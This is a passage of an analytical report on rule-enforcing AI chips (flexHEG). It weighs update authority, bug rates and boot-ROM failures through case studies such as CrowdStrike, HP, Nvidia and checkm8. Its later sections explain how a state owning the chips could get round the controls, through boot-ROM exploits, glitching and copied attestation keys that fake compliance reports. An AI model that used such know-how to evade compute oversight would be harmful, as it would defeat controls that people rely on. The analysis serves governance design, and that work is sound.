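Formal proof is the best way known to get close to a flawless engine. A formal proof is a mathematical argument, checkable by computer, that a program does what its written specification says for every possible input. The best-known example is the proof of seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the core program that controls the rest of a computer's software). Its developers published the proof in 2009, covering about 8,700 lines of C code. It rules out whole classes of mistakes, such as reading past the end of a block of memory.

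The developers stated that the proof depended on the correctness of the compiler that turns C into machine code, some hand-written low-level code, the start-up code and the hardware. Later work extended the proof to the machine code on some processors. A proof of a rule engine would also depend on assumptions about the clock, the tamper sensors and the source of the FLOP counts.

Until recently, the work involved was the main reason not to attempt such a proof for a large engine. The seL4 proof took about 200,000 lines, or about 23 for each line of C. At the same ratio, a proof of the general rule engine would need 4.6 million lines. Both smaller engines are about as long as programs that people have already proved correct. But AI systems became much better at writing long, computer-checked proofs in 2025 and 2026. Approvers would not have to trust the AI that wrote a proof, because an ordinary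 program can check it. They could require a new proof with every update, which would leave human reviewers with less work.

Even a proof that takes little effort depends on a good specification. One flaw that Hania and colleagues' review found was in the design of live migration. Intel's firmware trusted a helper program to protect the data that identifies a virtual machine, but that same data was the only evidence that the helper was trustworthy. An attacker could supply a malicious helper and forge the identity of someone else's machine. A proof that the code matched the design would have succeeded despite this flaw. Trying to prove the stronger claim that nobody can forge a machine's identity would have exposed it, but someone would first have had to think of specifying that property.

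Three of the flaws that Swidowski and colleagues found arose because processors guess ahead and run instructions before finishing a safety check. Proofs about source code do not normally cover this behavior. So a proof that the code followed the design would probably have left at least four of the eleven flaws in version 1.5, reducing the number of flaws by a factor of less than three.

Rules about AI are also harder to specify than rules about virtual machines. Even a FLOP counter that was proved correct would leave open any loophole in the written rule, such as enlarging a model after training. "The developer ran the safety test properly" has no agreed mathematical definition. By Rice's theorem, no general method can determine from a program's text whether it will behave in a given way. Petrie and Aarne expect to avoid this problem by logging the operations the chip performs, though this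 only catches a violation once the run is under way.

### When new rules arrive as data

Counting only bug fixes biases the comparison against the general rule engine, because it can take new rules as data where a simpler engine may need new code.

Suppose the parties change the rules five times in five years. The licence check can absorb none of these changes, the threshold checker can absorb three (a new ceiling, for instance) and the general engine can absorb all five. The number of times somebody must replace the code is then:

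| | Replacements for new rules | Fixes at 10% a year | Total | Total at 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence check | 5 | 0.2 | 5.2 | 5.4 |
| Threshold checker | 2 | 2 | 4 | 5.9 |
| General rule engine | 0 | 39 | 39 | 78 |

The simplest engine is no longer the best at the slower rate, so the link between richer rules and more replacements is not a straight line. A little expressiveness saves more replacements than it causes, while a lot causes far more than it saves. (The licence check's five replacements assume that the parties want the chip, and not the people who issue licences, to apply each new rule.)

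For the general engine to come out ahead of the threshold checker, the density of flaws in both would have to fall about 19-fold, or about 37-fold if people find flaws at 30% a year. If only the general engine improved, a tenfold fall would be enough at the slower rate of discovery. Shrinking the general engine to 20,000 lines, which might be possible with a compact interpreter, would bring it roughly level with the threshold checker.

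Very frequent rule changes would also favour the general engine. If the threshold checker kept absorbing three in every five changes, the two engines would be level at about 93 rule changes in five years, or roughly one every three weeks.

One way to seek a nineteenfold fall is to use a better programming language. Rust automatically prevents most memory-safety flaws. Vander Stoep estimates that Android's Rust code has 0.2 such flaws per million lines, against about 1,000 for its C and C++, though the Rust estimate rests on a single flaw in five million lines, which the team fixed before release. That difference is far more than nineteenfold, but it covers only one kind of flaw. Memory-safety flaws have traditionally made up about 70% of vulnerabilities across the industry, so removing all of them would cut the total by a factor of 3.3. Rust would have helped less with TDX, where only one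 of the five flaws that Google's reviewers found in 2025 was an ordinary memory error, in the code that parses incoming migration data. Rust does not prevent speculative execution or logic errors like the one the debug-mode attack exploited.

The comparison can also use the number of flaws that people actually found in real code instead of the assumed density and rate. The general engine needs fewer replacements than the threshold checker only if people find fewer than about 0.0105 flaws per 1,000 lines while it is in service, or one in every 95,000 lines. The totals below include the threshold checker's two replacements for new rules.

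| Code | Source | Flaws found per 1,000 lines | Total for general engine | Total for threshold checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android, Rust (memory safety only) | Vander Stoep | 0.0002 | 0.04 | 2.0 |
| OpenBSD, average | Ozment and Schechter | 0.0066 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| OpenBSD 2.4, new code | Ozment and Schechter | 0.033 | 6.6 | 2.3 |
| TDX 1.5, migration flaws from the 2025 review | Swidowski and colleagues | 0.086 | 17 | 2.9 |
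| TDX 1.5, migration flaws from both reviews | Hania and colleagues; Swidowski and colleagues | 0.20 | 40 | 4.0 |
| Android, C and C++ (memory safety only) | Vander Stoep | 1.0 | 200 | 12 |

These figures cover different lengths of time, and Intel may have fixed some of the earlier TDX flaws before customers had the firmware. Even so, the general engine does better only at OpenBSD's average density or below. It does worse with every figure for code whose main job is security except the Rust estimate, which omits most of the kinds of flaw that reviewers found in TDX.

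There could be fewer updates than fixes, because approvers can combine several fixes in one update. Intel dealt with all five flaws from Google's 2025 review in updates released between September and December of that year. If approvers released updates only once a quarter, the general engine would have at most 20 in five years, which is still five times the threshold checker's total. But a flaw that someone is already exploiting could not wait for the next quarterly update.

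New rules can also expose old bugs. Brady and colleagues point out that bugs left after testing may surface when people start to use a system differently. A new rule makes the general engine run code that earlier rules may never have used, so a rule change that needs no new code at first could lead to a fix months later. If each of the five rule changes exposed one extra flaw, the general engine's total would rise from 39 to 44.

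## Why a bug fix and a rule change need the same power

The number of fixes matters because a fix needs the power to replace the chip's logic, and the same power is enough to change the rules (premises 4 and 5).

### What a signature proves

A valid signature is very good evidence that someone with the private key approved exactly this file, but it doesn't show why they approved it or what the file will do.

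The hash that the approver signs is no help with that, because hash functions scramble any resemblance between files. Changing one character in a 200,000-line engine gives a hash as different from the old one as rewriting the whole engine would. A chip could compare the old and new files directly, but a small change can have a large effect. Suppose the threshold checker adds up a chip's work with this line:

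`total = total + ops`

An update changes it to:

`total = total + 2 * ops`

AI chips do much of their arithmetic with an instruction called fused multiply-add, which multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and is usually counted as two FLOP. If the hardware counter that supplies `ops` counts instructions, the old line recorded only half the work, and a developer could have used 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP under a ceiling of 10²⁶. In that case, the update fixes a bug. But if the counter already adds two for each instruction, the old line was correct, and the update lowers the real ceiling to 5 × 10²⁵. The chips would then stop a lawful run of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP before it finished.

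The file, its hash and its signatures are identical in both cases. To tell the cases apart, the chip would need information about how the counter works and what the parties meant by an operation. The parties may not know what they meant. If their agreement did not mention fused instructions, they could disagree about this update just as they could about counting auxiliary processes.

Requiring a mathematical proof with each update would not separate the power to fix bugs from the power to change rules, because the specification also has to define an operation. If nobody can change the specification after sale, nobody can correct a bad definition, but approvers who can change the specification can also change the rule.

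### How flexHEG treats the two

The flexHEG designs mostly handle fixes and rule changes together. Petrie and Aarne require enough of the parties named in advance to authorise any update, whether to the guarantees or to the logic that checks them. The first item in Aarne and Petrie's basic configuration begins "Firmware updates, i.e. rule changes". They mention patches that keep to "the spirit of the rules" in the same sentence as substantive changes to the rules.

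Petrie and Aarne suggest a partial separation, with fewer signatures required for changing one number within a set range. This could work because a chip can identify that type of update, even though it cannot determine whether an update is meant to fix a bug or change a rule.

Aarne and Petrie also consider building in rules about future rules, so that approvers could never send certain kinds of update. They find it difficult to write a precise rule against favouring or harming particular states. They worry, among other things, that a group of states could throttle a type of chip used mainly by a rival. Suppose an update doubled the count on only one model of chip, used mostly in one country. The update might be correcting a faulty counter, or the other approvers might be trying to slow the country down. A ban on treating chip models differently would prevent both the abuse and the repair.

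### Sending the rules as data

One objection to premise 5 is that these examples change code, which a chip doesn't have to allow. Designers could make the engine permanent and let approvers send only policies, which the engine would read as data. Approvers could then raise or lower a ceiling but not replace the engine.

CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, had a similar arrangement in July 2024. Its Falcon sensor, a program that looks for attacks, runs partly in the Windows kernel. New versions of the sensor contained code, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Between versions, the company sent out small "channel files" with patterns for the sensor to look for. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes this material as "configuration data; it is not code or a kernel driver". An interpreter already in the sensor read the files.

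The failure developed over five months:

1. In February 2024 the company released a sensor version that could inspect messages between programs. The definition of this feature listed 21 fields, but the code supplied only 20 values.
2. In March and April the company sent out four updates that used the feature. They all worked, because they accepted anything in the 21st field and the interpreter never had to read it.
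3. On 19 July, at 04:09 UTC, the company released a file that looked for something specific in the 21st field. A checking program had approved the file, because it also assumed that there would be 21 values.
4. The interpreter tried to read a value that did not exist, went past the end of its list and crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Withdrawing the file did not fix computers that had already crashed. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), people had to repair these by hand at first, and automated methods followed on 22 July.

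The data caused the crash because of a flaw in the interpreter's code, which lacked a check. CrowdStrike added the check on 25 July and expected to have it generally available by 9 August, three weeks after the crash. If the interpreter had been in mask ROM, the company could never have added it. So premise 4 holds in this case, since removing the flaw took new code.

The objection is partly right, though. CrowdStrike also changed its checking program to reject any file that looked for something specific in the 21st field. This protected the old sensors without changing their code, but nobody could then use the field.

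Approvers could sometimes work around a bug in a rule engine by changing the policy instead of the code. If the threshold checker counts only half of the work, they can send a new ceiling of 5 × 10²⁵, and the chips will enforce the agreed 10²⁶. But anyone who reads only the policy will think the rule is twice as strict as it is. The workaround also works only when the error is the same for every run. If the engine merges logs wrongly, the shortfall depends on how the chips exchanged data, so no single ceiling can correct it.

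Limiting approvers to data narrows their power but doesn't separate fixes from rule changes, because changing a number can repair a bug and editing code can change a limit.

CrowdStrike also took less care with data updates than with code. It released new sensor versions in stages, starting with its own staff, but it did not do this for channel files, and customers could not delay them. It has since staged the release of these files and let customers choose when to install them. Approvers who thought of policies as harmless data might make the same mistake. If a badly formed policy crashed every guarantee processor in a fleet, the AI chips would presumably stop too. The signature checker would therefore need to start before the engine and work without it, so that the chips could still accept a correction.

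### Repairs that took something away

Three other companies used an update channel that customers relied on for repairs to take away something the product could already do.

On 28 March 2010 Sony announced that the next system update for its PlayStation 3 console would remove "Install Other OS", a feature that let owners of older models run another operating system, such as Linux. Sony's *PS3 Firmware (v3.21) Update* (2010) gives the reason as "security concerns". The update came out on 1 April.

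Owners could refuse the update, but they would lose access to Sony's online network and to any new game or film that required it. Owners who accepted it could no longer reach the files they had stored under the other operating system.

Owners sued. A judge dismissed the case, but an appeals court partly revived it in April 2014, Courthouse News reported. Under a deal proposed in 2016, Sony would have paid $55 to people who had used the feature and $9 to other owners. The two sides thought it would cover about 10 million owners, according to Fortune (2016). Courthouse News' *PlayStation Settlement* reported that the final settlement was for $3.75 million, or less than 40 cents for each of those owners. The court approved it on 8 June 2018, eight years after the update.

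In September 2016 some HP inkjet printers began to reject cartridges from other makers that had worked until then. HP explained in *Dedicated to the best printing experience* (2016) that a firmware update had changed how the printers authenticate cartridges, to protect HP's intellectual property and to protect customers from counterfeits. HP apologised for communicating badly and offered an optional update that removed the block.

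*Say No to DRM* (2016), Cory Doctorow's open letter for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, accused HP of disguising the change as a security update. The letter cites reports that HP distributed the software in March and that the block stayed dormant for six months.

Australia's consumer regulator, the ACCC, objected that HP had changed what the printers could do after people bought them, without telling the owners. Many owners saw an error message that wrongly described the cartridge as damaged. HP admitted that it had probably broken Australian consumer law and agreed to pay A$50 to each customer whose cartridge the printer had refused. The regulator thought that more than 2,000 customers were likely to have been affected, or around 1% of the roughly 220,000 printers sold, so most owners probably never noticed.

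HP kept using updates to block other makers' cartridges. TechSpot reported that another update in November 2020 enabled or re-enabled the block on some models. That month, Italy's competition authority fined HP €10 million, according to Euroconsumers, a consumer group that later reached its own settlement with the company. In a US settlement over the 2020 update, HP agreed to let owners of certain models decline updates that carry the block, according to RTM World's *HP Escapes Monetary Penalties in Class-Action Settlement*. HP now tells customers on its website that its updates can protect against security threats and also block other makers' cartridges, "including cartridges that work today".

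Transactional Synchronization Extensions (TSX) is a feature of Intel processors for programs whose threads share data. It lets a thread carry out a group of memory operations as a single transaction, which the processor cancels if another thread interferes. Intel once advertised speed-ups of up to 40% on certain tasks and four to five times in database benchmarks, according to bit-tech's *Microcode updates to disable Intel TSX are on the way*.

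But the feature had a flaw that could make memory operations take effect in the wrong order. Intel (2021) describes two rounds of changes to the processors' microcode, the rewritable low-level code inside them. In October 2018 Intel switched off one of the feature's two interfaces and disabled the other in two special operating modes. In June 2021 it made every transaction fail by default on its sixth-, seventh- and eighth-generation Core processors and some Xeon server processors. Programs still ran, because software that uses TSX must include a slower alternative. Developers could switch the feature back on, but Intel warned them not to do so in finished products.

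Intel's decision to switch off TSX is the clearest case of an honest repair that was also a loss for some owners. Wrong results are a good reason to disable a feature, and Intel had no obvious commercial reason to disable one it had advertised. The repair required only the power to switch features off, so a fix does not always need the power to write new logic. But that narrower power would still have let Intel disable TSX for a bad reason.

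The 2018 change also made one of the performance counters on the affected processors unreliable until the 2021 update. A policy engine that relied on that counter to count operations could have begun to miscount after a repair to an unrelated part of the chip.

### An update that lifted a limit by accident

Nvidia made the opposite mistake in 2021. It wanted its new RTX 3060 graphics card to go to gamers, not to cryptocurrency miners, who earn digital coins by doing large amounts of computation. *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) announced that the card's drivers, the software that operates it, would detect Ethereum mining and cut the mining speed by about half. Nvidia did not limit cards it had already sold, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia is 'not limiting the performance of GPUs already sold'*.

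The card was a simple version of a rule-enforcing chip, since it allowed some computations and slowed others. It went on sale on 25 February. In March Nvidia released a developer driver, version 470.05, that lacked part of the limiter. Notebookcheck reported that mining speed rose from 25 million calculations a second back to between 45 and 50 million. Nvidia said the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development".

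The cards checked signatures to keep out altered drivers, but this was a genuine Nvidia driver with a valid signature, so the cards accepted it (Smith, 2021, *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*). Nvidia withdrew it, but people already had copies, and it had no expiry date. The limit remained in some set-ups because some other checks still worked, such as one on the type of connection between the card and the computer.

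On 29 April Nvidia released driver 466.27 and required that version or a newer one on cards shipped from mid-May. Driver 466.27 was newer than the faulty 470.05 despite its lower number, so a card that only compared version numbers would have accepted the faulty driver. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle*, guessed that Nvidia had blown a fuse or two on the new cards to enforce the requirement. Owners of the earlier cards could keep using the faulty driver.

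FlexHEG would have handled this mistake better than Nvidia did. Several approvers would have had to miss the error, and the faulty version would have expired, after three months in its designers' example. Rollback protection would then have kept it from returning. But in 90 days, 100,000 chips each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second could still do about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, three times the ceiling in the running example. Approvers would want to force a correction sooner, so the power to force updates, which worries owners, is also the best remedy for a mistake like Nvidia's.

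### How far the power widened

The paradox also depends on premise 6, that the limits on update authority loosen as people use it. Update authority can widen in five senses, and which of these occur varies across the five cases.

| Case | More often | Over more code | Faster | Less scrutiny | Fewer signers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | No | No | Yes: data updates skipped the staged release that code went through | Yes: fewer tests than for code, and no customer control | No |
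| Sony, 2010 | No | Yes: one update removed a whole operating mode | No: Sony gave four days' notice | Unclear | No |
| HP, 2016 and 2020 | Yes: HP sends periodic updates to keep the block working | Yes: a repair channel came to control which ink owners could use | No: the 2016 block reportedly lay dormant for six months | Yes: owners did not know what the update contained | No |
| Intel, 2018 and 2021 | No | Yes: from part of TSX to all of it | No: the second step took almost three years | No | No |
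| Nvidia, 2021 | No | No | No | Yes: the company signed a build with internal code in it | No |

None of these cases could show a fall in the number of signers, because one company controlled the updates throughout. The evidence on scrutiny is also weaker than the table suggests, because it shows only that checks were poor at a particular moment. Showing that they had got worse through use would require a record over several years.

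Some limits on updates tightened after failures. CrowdStrike introduced staged releases and customer control, and some HP printer owners won the right to decline updates. Public embarrassment and lawsuits can work against the loosening predicted in premise 6, although Sony console owners waited eight years for a small payment.

The cases are much better evidence for premise 5. Sony and HP each used an ordinary firmware update to take away something owners already had, and neither needed new technical power to do it.

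### Most updates are ordinary repairs

A fair objection is that these cases are famous because they are unusual. Microsoft called significant incidents like CrowdStrike's infrequent. Most updates fix something and usually leave owners better off. The Electronic Frontier Foundation relied on the same point in its letter complaining about HP. It argued that printers will always have new security holes, so customers need to be able to trust updates, and that HP had given tens of millions of people a reason to avoid them.

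All of this is compatible with premise 5, which is about what the power allows, not how often anyone misuses it. The reply does affect how much the premise matters, depending on how many fixes an engine needs. Suppose, for illustration, that one fix in 40 also changes a rule that some party thought was settled. The general rule engine, with 39 expected fixes over five years, would have about one such dispute in that time. The threshold checker, with two fixes over the same period, would have about one in a hundred years. As long as the fraction is the same for both engines, the general engine would have about twenty times as many disputes.

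FlexHEG also differs from the commercial cases in ways that help owners. HP could act alone and in secret, whereas a flexHEG update would need signatures from several approvers with different interests, and outsiders could read the open-source code before it reached a chip. A hidden block like HP's would therefore be much harder to introduce. Openness would not help, though, if the parties could all read the doubled count and still disagreed about what they had meant by an operation.

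FlexHEG takes away the option of refusing updates. A PlayStation owner who wanted to keep Linux could stay on the old firmware and give up online play, but a flexHEG chip's owner could keep the old firmware only until it expired.

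## Boot code that cannot be changed: what happened when it failed

Premise 3 of the paradox is that someone must fix a known flaw while the chips are in service. A chip's first boot code is a test of this premise because it sits in mask ROM and cannot be fixed after the chip leaves the factory. Since 2018, researchers have published serious flaws in the boot ROMs of Apple, Nvidia and Intel chips, and each company had to respond without patching the faulty code.

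### Why the first code is permanent

In secure boot, nothing checks the first stage. An attacker who could rewrite it could remove the signature check it runs on the next stage and load any software. Storing the first stage in mask ROM, which can't be rewritten, prevents this.

Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices* describes what happens when a phone is turned on. The main processor first runs the boot ROM, which contains Apple's public key. The ROM uses the key to check that Apple signed the next program, iBoot, which then checks and starts the core of the operating system. If a stage fails to load, the phone enters a recovery mode, and the owner can restore it from a computer over USB. The deepest recovery mode, Device Firmware Update (DFU), runs from the ROM itself because it has to work when nothing else on the phone does.

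Boot code that cannot be changed protects owners as long as the code is sound. Katherine Temkin, a researcher who reported the flaw in Nvidia's ROM, argued that if makers could patch a boot ROM after sale, an attacker with a strong enough exploit could install patches too. Kotaku Australia quotes Temkin calling immutability "actually a good thing in terms of security". The chipmaker NXP built a ROM-patching controller into some of its small processors, and *SoK* (2024), a survey of such chips, lists two security flaws in the controller itself.

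MITRE's *TID-220*, an entry in a public catalogue of threats to devices, warns that if boot code is permanent, nobody can patch a flaw in it or replace a leaked key, and owners may have to take the affected devices out of service. Allowing some patches reduces the problem, but MITRE's *CWE-1310* points out that part of the code will always be unpatchable, because something has to start the hardware and check the signatures on the patches.

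The table shows what happened in four cases when such code failed. The last column gives the time from the first sale of an affected device until the flaw became public.

| Flaw | Made public | What went wrong | Access needed | Chips affected | Years on sale first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tegra X1 | April 2018 | Code copied in more data than it had room for | The device, a USB cable and recovery mode | Some Nvidia Tegra chips released before 2016 | About 3 |
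| CVE-2019-0090 | May 2019 | A memory guard was off for a moment at start-up | Physical access, though researchers thought software access might sometimes do | Most Intel chipsets from 2015 to 2019 | Nearly 4 |
| checkm8 | September 2019 | Code used memory it had already released | The device, a USB cable and recovery mode | Apple A5 to A11 | About 8 |
| usbliter8 | June 2026 | A USB controller bug, with a memory guard left off | The same, plus a small circuit board | Apple A12, A13, S4 and S5 | Nearly 8 |

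### Apple's two flaws

A researcher who goes by axi0mX published checkm8, a working exploit for Apple's boot ROM. The flaw was a use-after-free, meaning the code kept using memory it had already released for other uses. It affected iPhones from the 4S to the X and some iPads, watches and other devices. Hundreds of millions of vulnerable devices were in use, according to an interview with axi0mX in Zeus News. Apple was still selling two vulnerable models, an entry-level iPad and the iPod touch, according to iMore's *Checkm8, the iPhone 4s to iPhone X bootrom exploit, explained*.

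Hatleback, Dormann and Manion, writing for the CERT Coordination Center, which publishes warnings about security flaws, said that to use the exploit an attacker had to have the device in hand and plug it into a computer in DFU mode. Restarting the device undid the attack. The three writers knew of no practical solution, and said that only a device with a different chip was guaranteed to be immune.

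Apple already sold such devices, having released phones with the A12 chip a year earlier. The developer told Ars Technica that the exploit relied on several bugs and no longer worked on newer phones because Apple had fixed some of them.

In June 2026 the security firm Paradigm Shift published an exploit for the A12. Paradigm Shift's *Introducing usbliter8* (2026) explains that it depends on two separate faults:

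- *A bug in the USB controller.* The controller, a Synopsys design, can lose track of where in memory to put incoming data when it receives packets smaller than the standard allows.
- *A configuration choice in the boot ROM.* A second component can confine the controller to its own area of memory, but the ROM on these chips left that protection off. Misplaced data could therefore overwrite memory that the boot code was using.

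Either of two precautions would have blocked the exploit, and the neighbouring chips each had one. The A11's USB code resets the controller's position after every packet, so the error never builds up, according to Paganini (2026), in *usbliter8 Brings Unpatchable BootROM Exploit to Apple A12 and A13 Devices*. The A14 and later chips switch the memory protection on, which makes the controller bug harmless. The A12 and A13 had neither, so although the A12 closed the hole behind checkm8, it had another that the A11 did not.

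The A13 also had a defence called pointer authentication, which is meant to stop attackers from diverting a running program. It made the exploit harder to write but did not prevent it.

Apple's software updates could not remove the flaw, even though TechSpot reported that the affected chips still ran the latest iOS. Less than a month after the exploit appeared, Elcomsoft, which sells tools for extracting data from phones, published *A12 usbliter8 BootROM sigpatches* (2026) and was already adding usbliter8 to its product. It also counted the A12X and A12Z chips in some iPad Pros as vulnerable, although the published exploit did not yet cover them.

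### Nvidia's Tegra X1

The Tegra X1, the processor in Nintendo's Switch games console, had a buffer overflow in its recovery mode. The ROM copied more data than it had room for and overwrote the memory that followed. NVD's *CVE-2018-6242 Detail*, the US government's official entry for the flaw, describes the attacker as someone with access to the USB port who can force the device to restart in recovery mode.

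Here the likely attacker was the console's owner, who might want to run other software or pirated games. fail0verflow's *ShofEL2, a Tegra X1 and Nintendo Switch exploit* reports that the exploit could extract every cryptographic key on the console. It also left no trace that existing software could detect.

Several groups had found the flaw independently. The console hacking group fail0verflow had told Google and agreed to wait 90 days before publishing, but somebody else released the details two days before the deadline. Another team first read the ROM's contents by glitching, which means disturbing a chip at a precise moment so that it makes a mistake. *Methodically Defeating Nintendo Switch Security* (2019) recounts that the team then suspected USB because the protocol is complicated. Recovery mode was also the only way to send data to the ROM from outside. After building a simulation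 of the chip, the team found the bug with little effort.

Nvidia had allowed for small ROM patches, but only in the factory, where the maker could store them in one-time fuses before locking the fuses. Nintendo used such a patch to fix the flaw in new consoles. Engadget's *Nintendo reportedly closes 'unpatchable' flaw in new Switch units* (2018) reported the repaired models in July, less than three months after the flaw became public. By then Nintendo had sold nearly 20 million consoles, going by the sales figure in *Nintendo Wants to Re-Energize the Switch With a New Model in 2019* (Dobush, 2018), and nobody could add the patch to those.

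### Intel's management engine

Intel's flaw was in the Converged Security and Management Engine, a small separate processor in most of its chipsets that checks the firmware of other components and holds the keys for attestation. A hardware guard controls which components can write to the engine's memory. On the affected chips, the guard is off when the engine starts, and the engine's ROM takes several hundred microseconds to turn it on. Intel (2020) explains that another component running an attacker's firmware could read or alter the engine's memory during that time.

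An Intel partner reported the flaw first, and the security firm Positive Technologies found it later, according to Intel (2019). Intel classed it as an attack that needs physical access, but Positive Technologies thought that some versions of the attack might work through software alone and that Intel's update had closed only one route, as TechCentral.ie's *Intel CSME flaw is unpatchable, researchers warn* reported. Intel replied that its latest firmware stopped the known attacks. In April 2020, Intel said in *Determine security ramifications to protect personal data and information* that it knew of no real-world use of the flaw.

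Intel could do more than Apple because the attack needed help from another component at the right moment. On one family of chips, Intel's firmware update disconnects the other components before the engine sleeps or resets and reconnects them once the guard is on. The update protects a machine only while it is installed, though, and anyone with physical access could reinstall older firmware unless the chip has hardware rollback protection. According to Intel's list, four of the eight chip families it covers don't support that protection.

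The flaw also threatened Intel's procedure for restoring trust after a break-in. Normally Intel revokes the compromised attestation keys and issues new ones to machines with updated firmware. The engine's ROM helps prove that the firmware is new, so Intel concedes that it cannot issue new keys securely if an attacker has compromised the ROM.

### The way in was usually the repair feature

Three of the four flaws were in USB recovery, the feature for loading new firmware when the old firmware fails. The fourth, Intel's, came from the order in which the chip switched on its protections.

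Recovery mode explains the pattern because it adds a USB connection that takes data from whatever is plugged into it, and the ROM has to handle that data before checking any signature. A boot ROM that only read a file from internal storage, checked its signature and ran it would give an attacker very little to work on.

At the flaw density assumed earlier, and if flaws occur independently, about 61% of designs the size of the licence check would have no flaws. Adding 2,000 lines of USB code would lower that share to 22%. The extra lines probably have more flaws than average, since they handle an attacker's data directly.

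Making the upper layers of a chip easy to repair puts more code into the bottom layer, which nobody can repair. For example, a guarantee processor without a recovery mode would have a smaller ROM, but an update that failed halfway could leave an expensive AI chip useless until somebody returned it to the factory.

### What makers could still do

Only a new chip revision fully fixed these flaws. Nintendo changed its consoles in the factory, Intel turned the memory guard on by default in later chips, and Apple's A14 removed the flaw found in the A12 and A13. Affected older devices still have the flaw, and Paradigm Shift advised their owners to move to newer ones.

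*Removing the feature* can work when the flaw is in something the device can do without. Cisco used the Tegra X1 in some of its products and released an update that permanently disables recovery mode. Cisco (2018) states that the mode stays off even if a customer goes back to older software. The update protects a customer from a thief with a USB cable, but it doesn't stop a customer who wants to use the exploit, because they can do so before installing it.

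Protections elsewhere on the chip did the most for owners of Apple devices. The Secure Enclave is a separate processor that holds the keys to the owner's data and starts from its own ROM. Apple designed it with another break in the main boot ROM in mind, according to Trail of Bits' *Tethered jailbreaks are back* (2019). Apple's *Protecting keys in alternate boot modes* explains that on the A12, if the main processor has entered recovery mode, the Enclave's ROM locks a setting that the chip needs to produce the keys for passcode-protected data. Paganini notes that the usbliter8 research did not show a break of the Enclave, though Paradigm Shift warned that control of the boot ROM might open new routes to it.

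Older Apple chips needed a change in the Enclave's software. With iOS 14, Apple made the Enclave on the A10 and later chips crash the device if anyone asked it to decrypt user data after a start in DFU mode. The checkra1n project, which builds tools on checkm8, could get round this on the A10 through a second flaw, in the Enclave itself, but was not sure it could do the same on the A11. Elcomsoft still tells examiners in *Using and Troubleshooting the checkm8 Exploit* to turn off the passcode on A11 phones running iOS 14 or 15, which they can do only if they already know it. The protection therefore held up on the A11, even though that chip's main boot ROM was completely open to attack.

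FlexHEG has a similar division between the guarantee processor and the AI chip. If the AI chip's boot ROM failed, the guarantee processor could still control what goes in and out of the chip. But if the guarantee processor's own ROM failed, the design has no other processor to limit the damage.

The standard advice was to keep physical custody of devices. Intel told users to keep possession of their machines, and Paganini recommended that organisations treat custody of affected devices as a security measure. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Unpatchable BootROM Flaw Impacts Apple A12, A13 Chips*, the main danger was to devices that had been seized, stolen or left unattended.

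*Denying trust* means that other systems stop relying on the affected chips. Engadget's *Hackers find an 'unpatchable' way to breach the Nintendo Switch* (2018) suggested that Nintendo might detect hacked consoles and lock them out of online play. Intel says video services might send only lower-quality video to affected computers.

How well this works depends on whether the chips share keys. MITRE describes a line of Siemens industrial controllers that shared the same secret material, so anyone who extracted it from one unit could prepare altered firmware that the others would accept. Positive Technologies warned of a similar problem at Intel, where one hardware key protected the secrets of a whole generation of chipsets. If every chip has its own key, other parties can in principle reject one chip and still trust the rest. A boot-ROM flaw weakens this protection, because every chip with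 that ROM is open to the same attack and nobody can tell from a signature which chips an attacker has already compromised.

### When the attacker owns the chip

For phones, premise 3 turned out to be too strong. Apple did not fix the ROM flaw that checkm8 exploits, but people kept using the phones. Most of the phones were safe enough because the attacker was not the owner and had to get hold of the phone first. Even then, the Secure Enclave protected the most valuable data.

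A state that wants to break a rule on training already has the chips, the cables and the time, so having to reach each chip is a small obstacle. If freeing one chip takes a technician ten minutes, freeing 100,000 would take about 16,700 hours, or 21 working days for 100 technicians. At the speed assumed earlier, 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for each chip, the freed chips could then reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days. The whole effort would take about two months, while phones vulnerable to checkm8 have now had the flaw for more than seven years.

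The other remedies also look weaker against such an owner:

- Custody is no help, since the owner has it.
- A protection in later firmware works only if the chip loads that firmware, and an attacker who controls the ROM can load something else. The expiry date on flexHEG's firmware has the same weakness if the guarantee processor's ROM is the part that fails.
- The sealed enclosure may not notice anything. Once the Apple and Tegra flaws were known, nobody had to open a chip to exploit them, because the attack came in through a port that the maker had provided. Sensors that detect drilling would have stayed silent.
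- Restarting a phone undoes checkm8, but a stolen key stays stolen. If an owner could copy the private attestation key out of a guarantee processor, an ordinary computer could go on signing statements that the chip was obeying the rule.

Denying trust would still work after a flaw in the guarantee processor's ROM became public, but the other parties would have to treat every chip with that ROM as unmonitored. They would also have reason to doubt those chips' earlier reports, because they could not be sure when their rival first found the flaw. They could not repair the arrangement until new chips replaced the old ones, which takes years.

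So premise 3 is much closer to true for a rule-enforcing chip than for a phone. But the premise is that someone must fix the flaw, and these cases show that sometimes nobody can. Designers can make a ROM flaw less damaging by giving the ROM less to do, or by not making the guarantee depend on a single processor. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* follows the same reasoning in proposing several different licence checks on each chip.

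A state could also attack a ROM whose code has no mistakes. The Switch team used glitching only to read the ROM, but the technique can also make a chip skip a check. *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (2021) studied a later Nvidia chip, the Tegra X2, and suggested that disturbing the voltage at the right moment during start-up could activate a hidden function for loading code. Tamper sensors matter more against such attacks because the attacker has to reach the chip's power supply.

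### Failures that never make the news

These four cases are a biased sample. A boot ROM that works for the life of its device never appears in a security bulletin, so these cases can't show how often boot ROMs fail. The affected products were also unusually attractive targets, because millions of people owned them and both hobbyists and police forces had reasons to want them unlocked.

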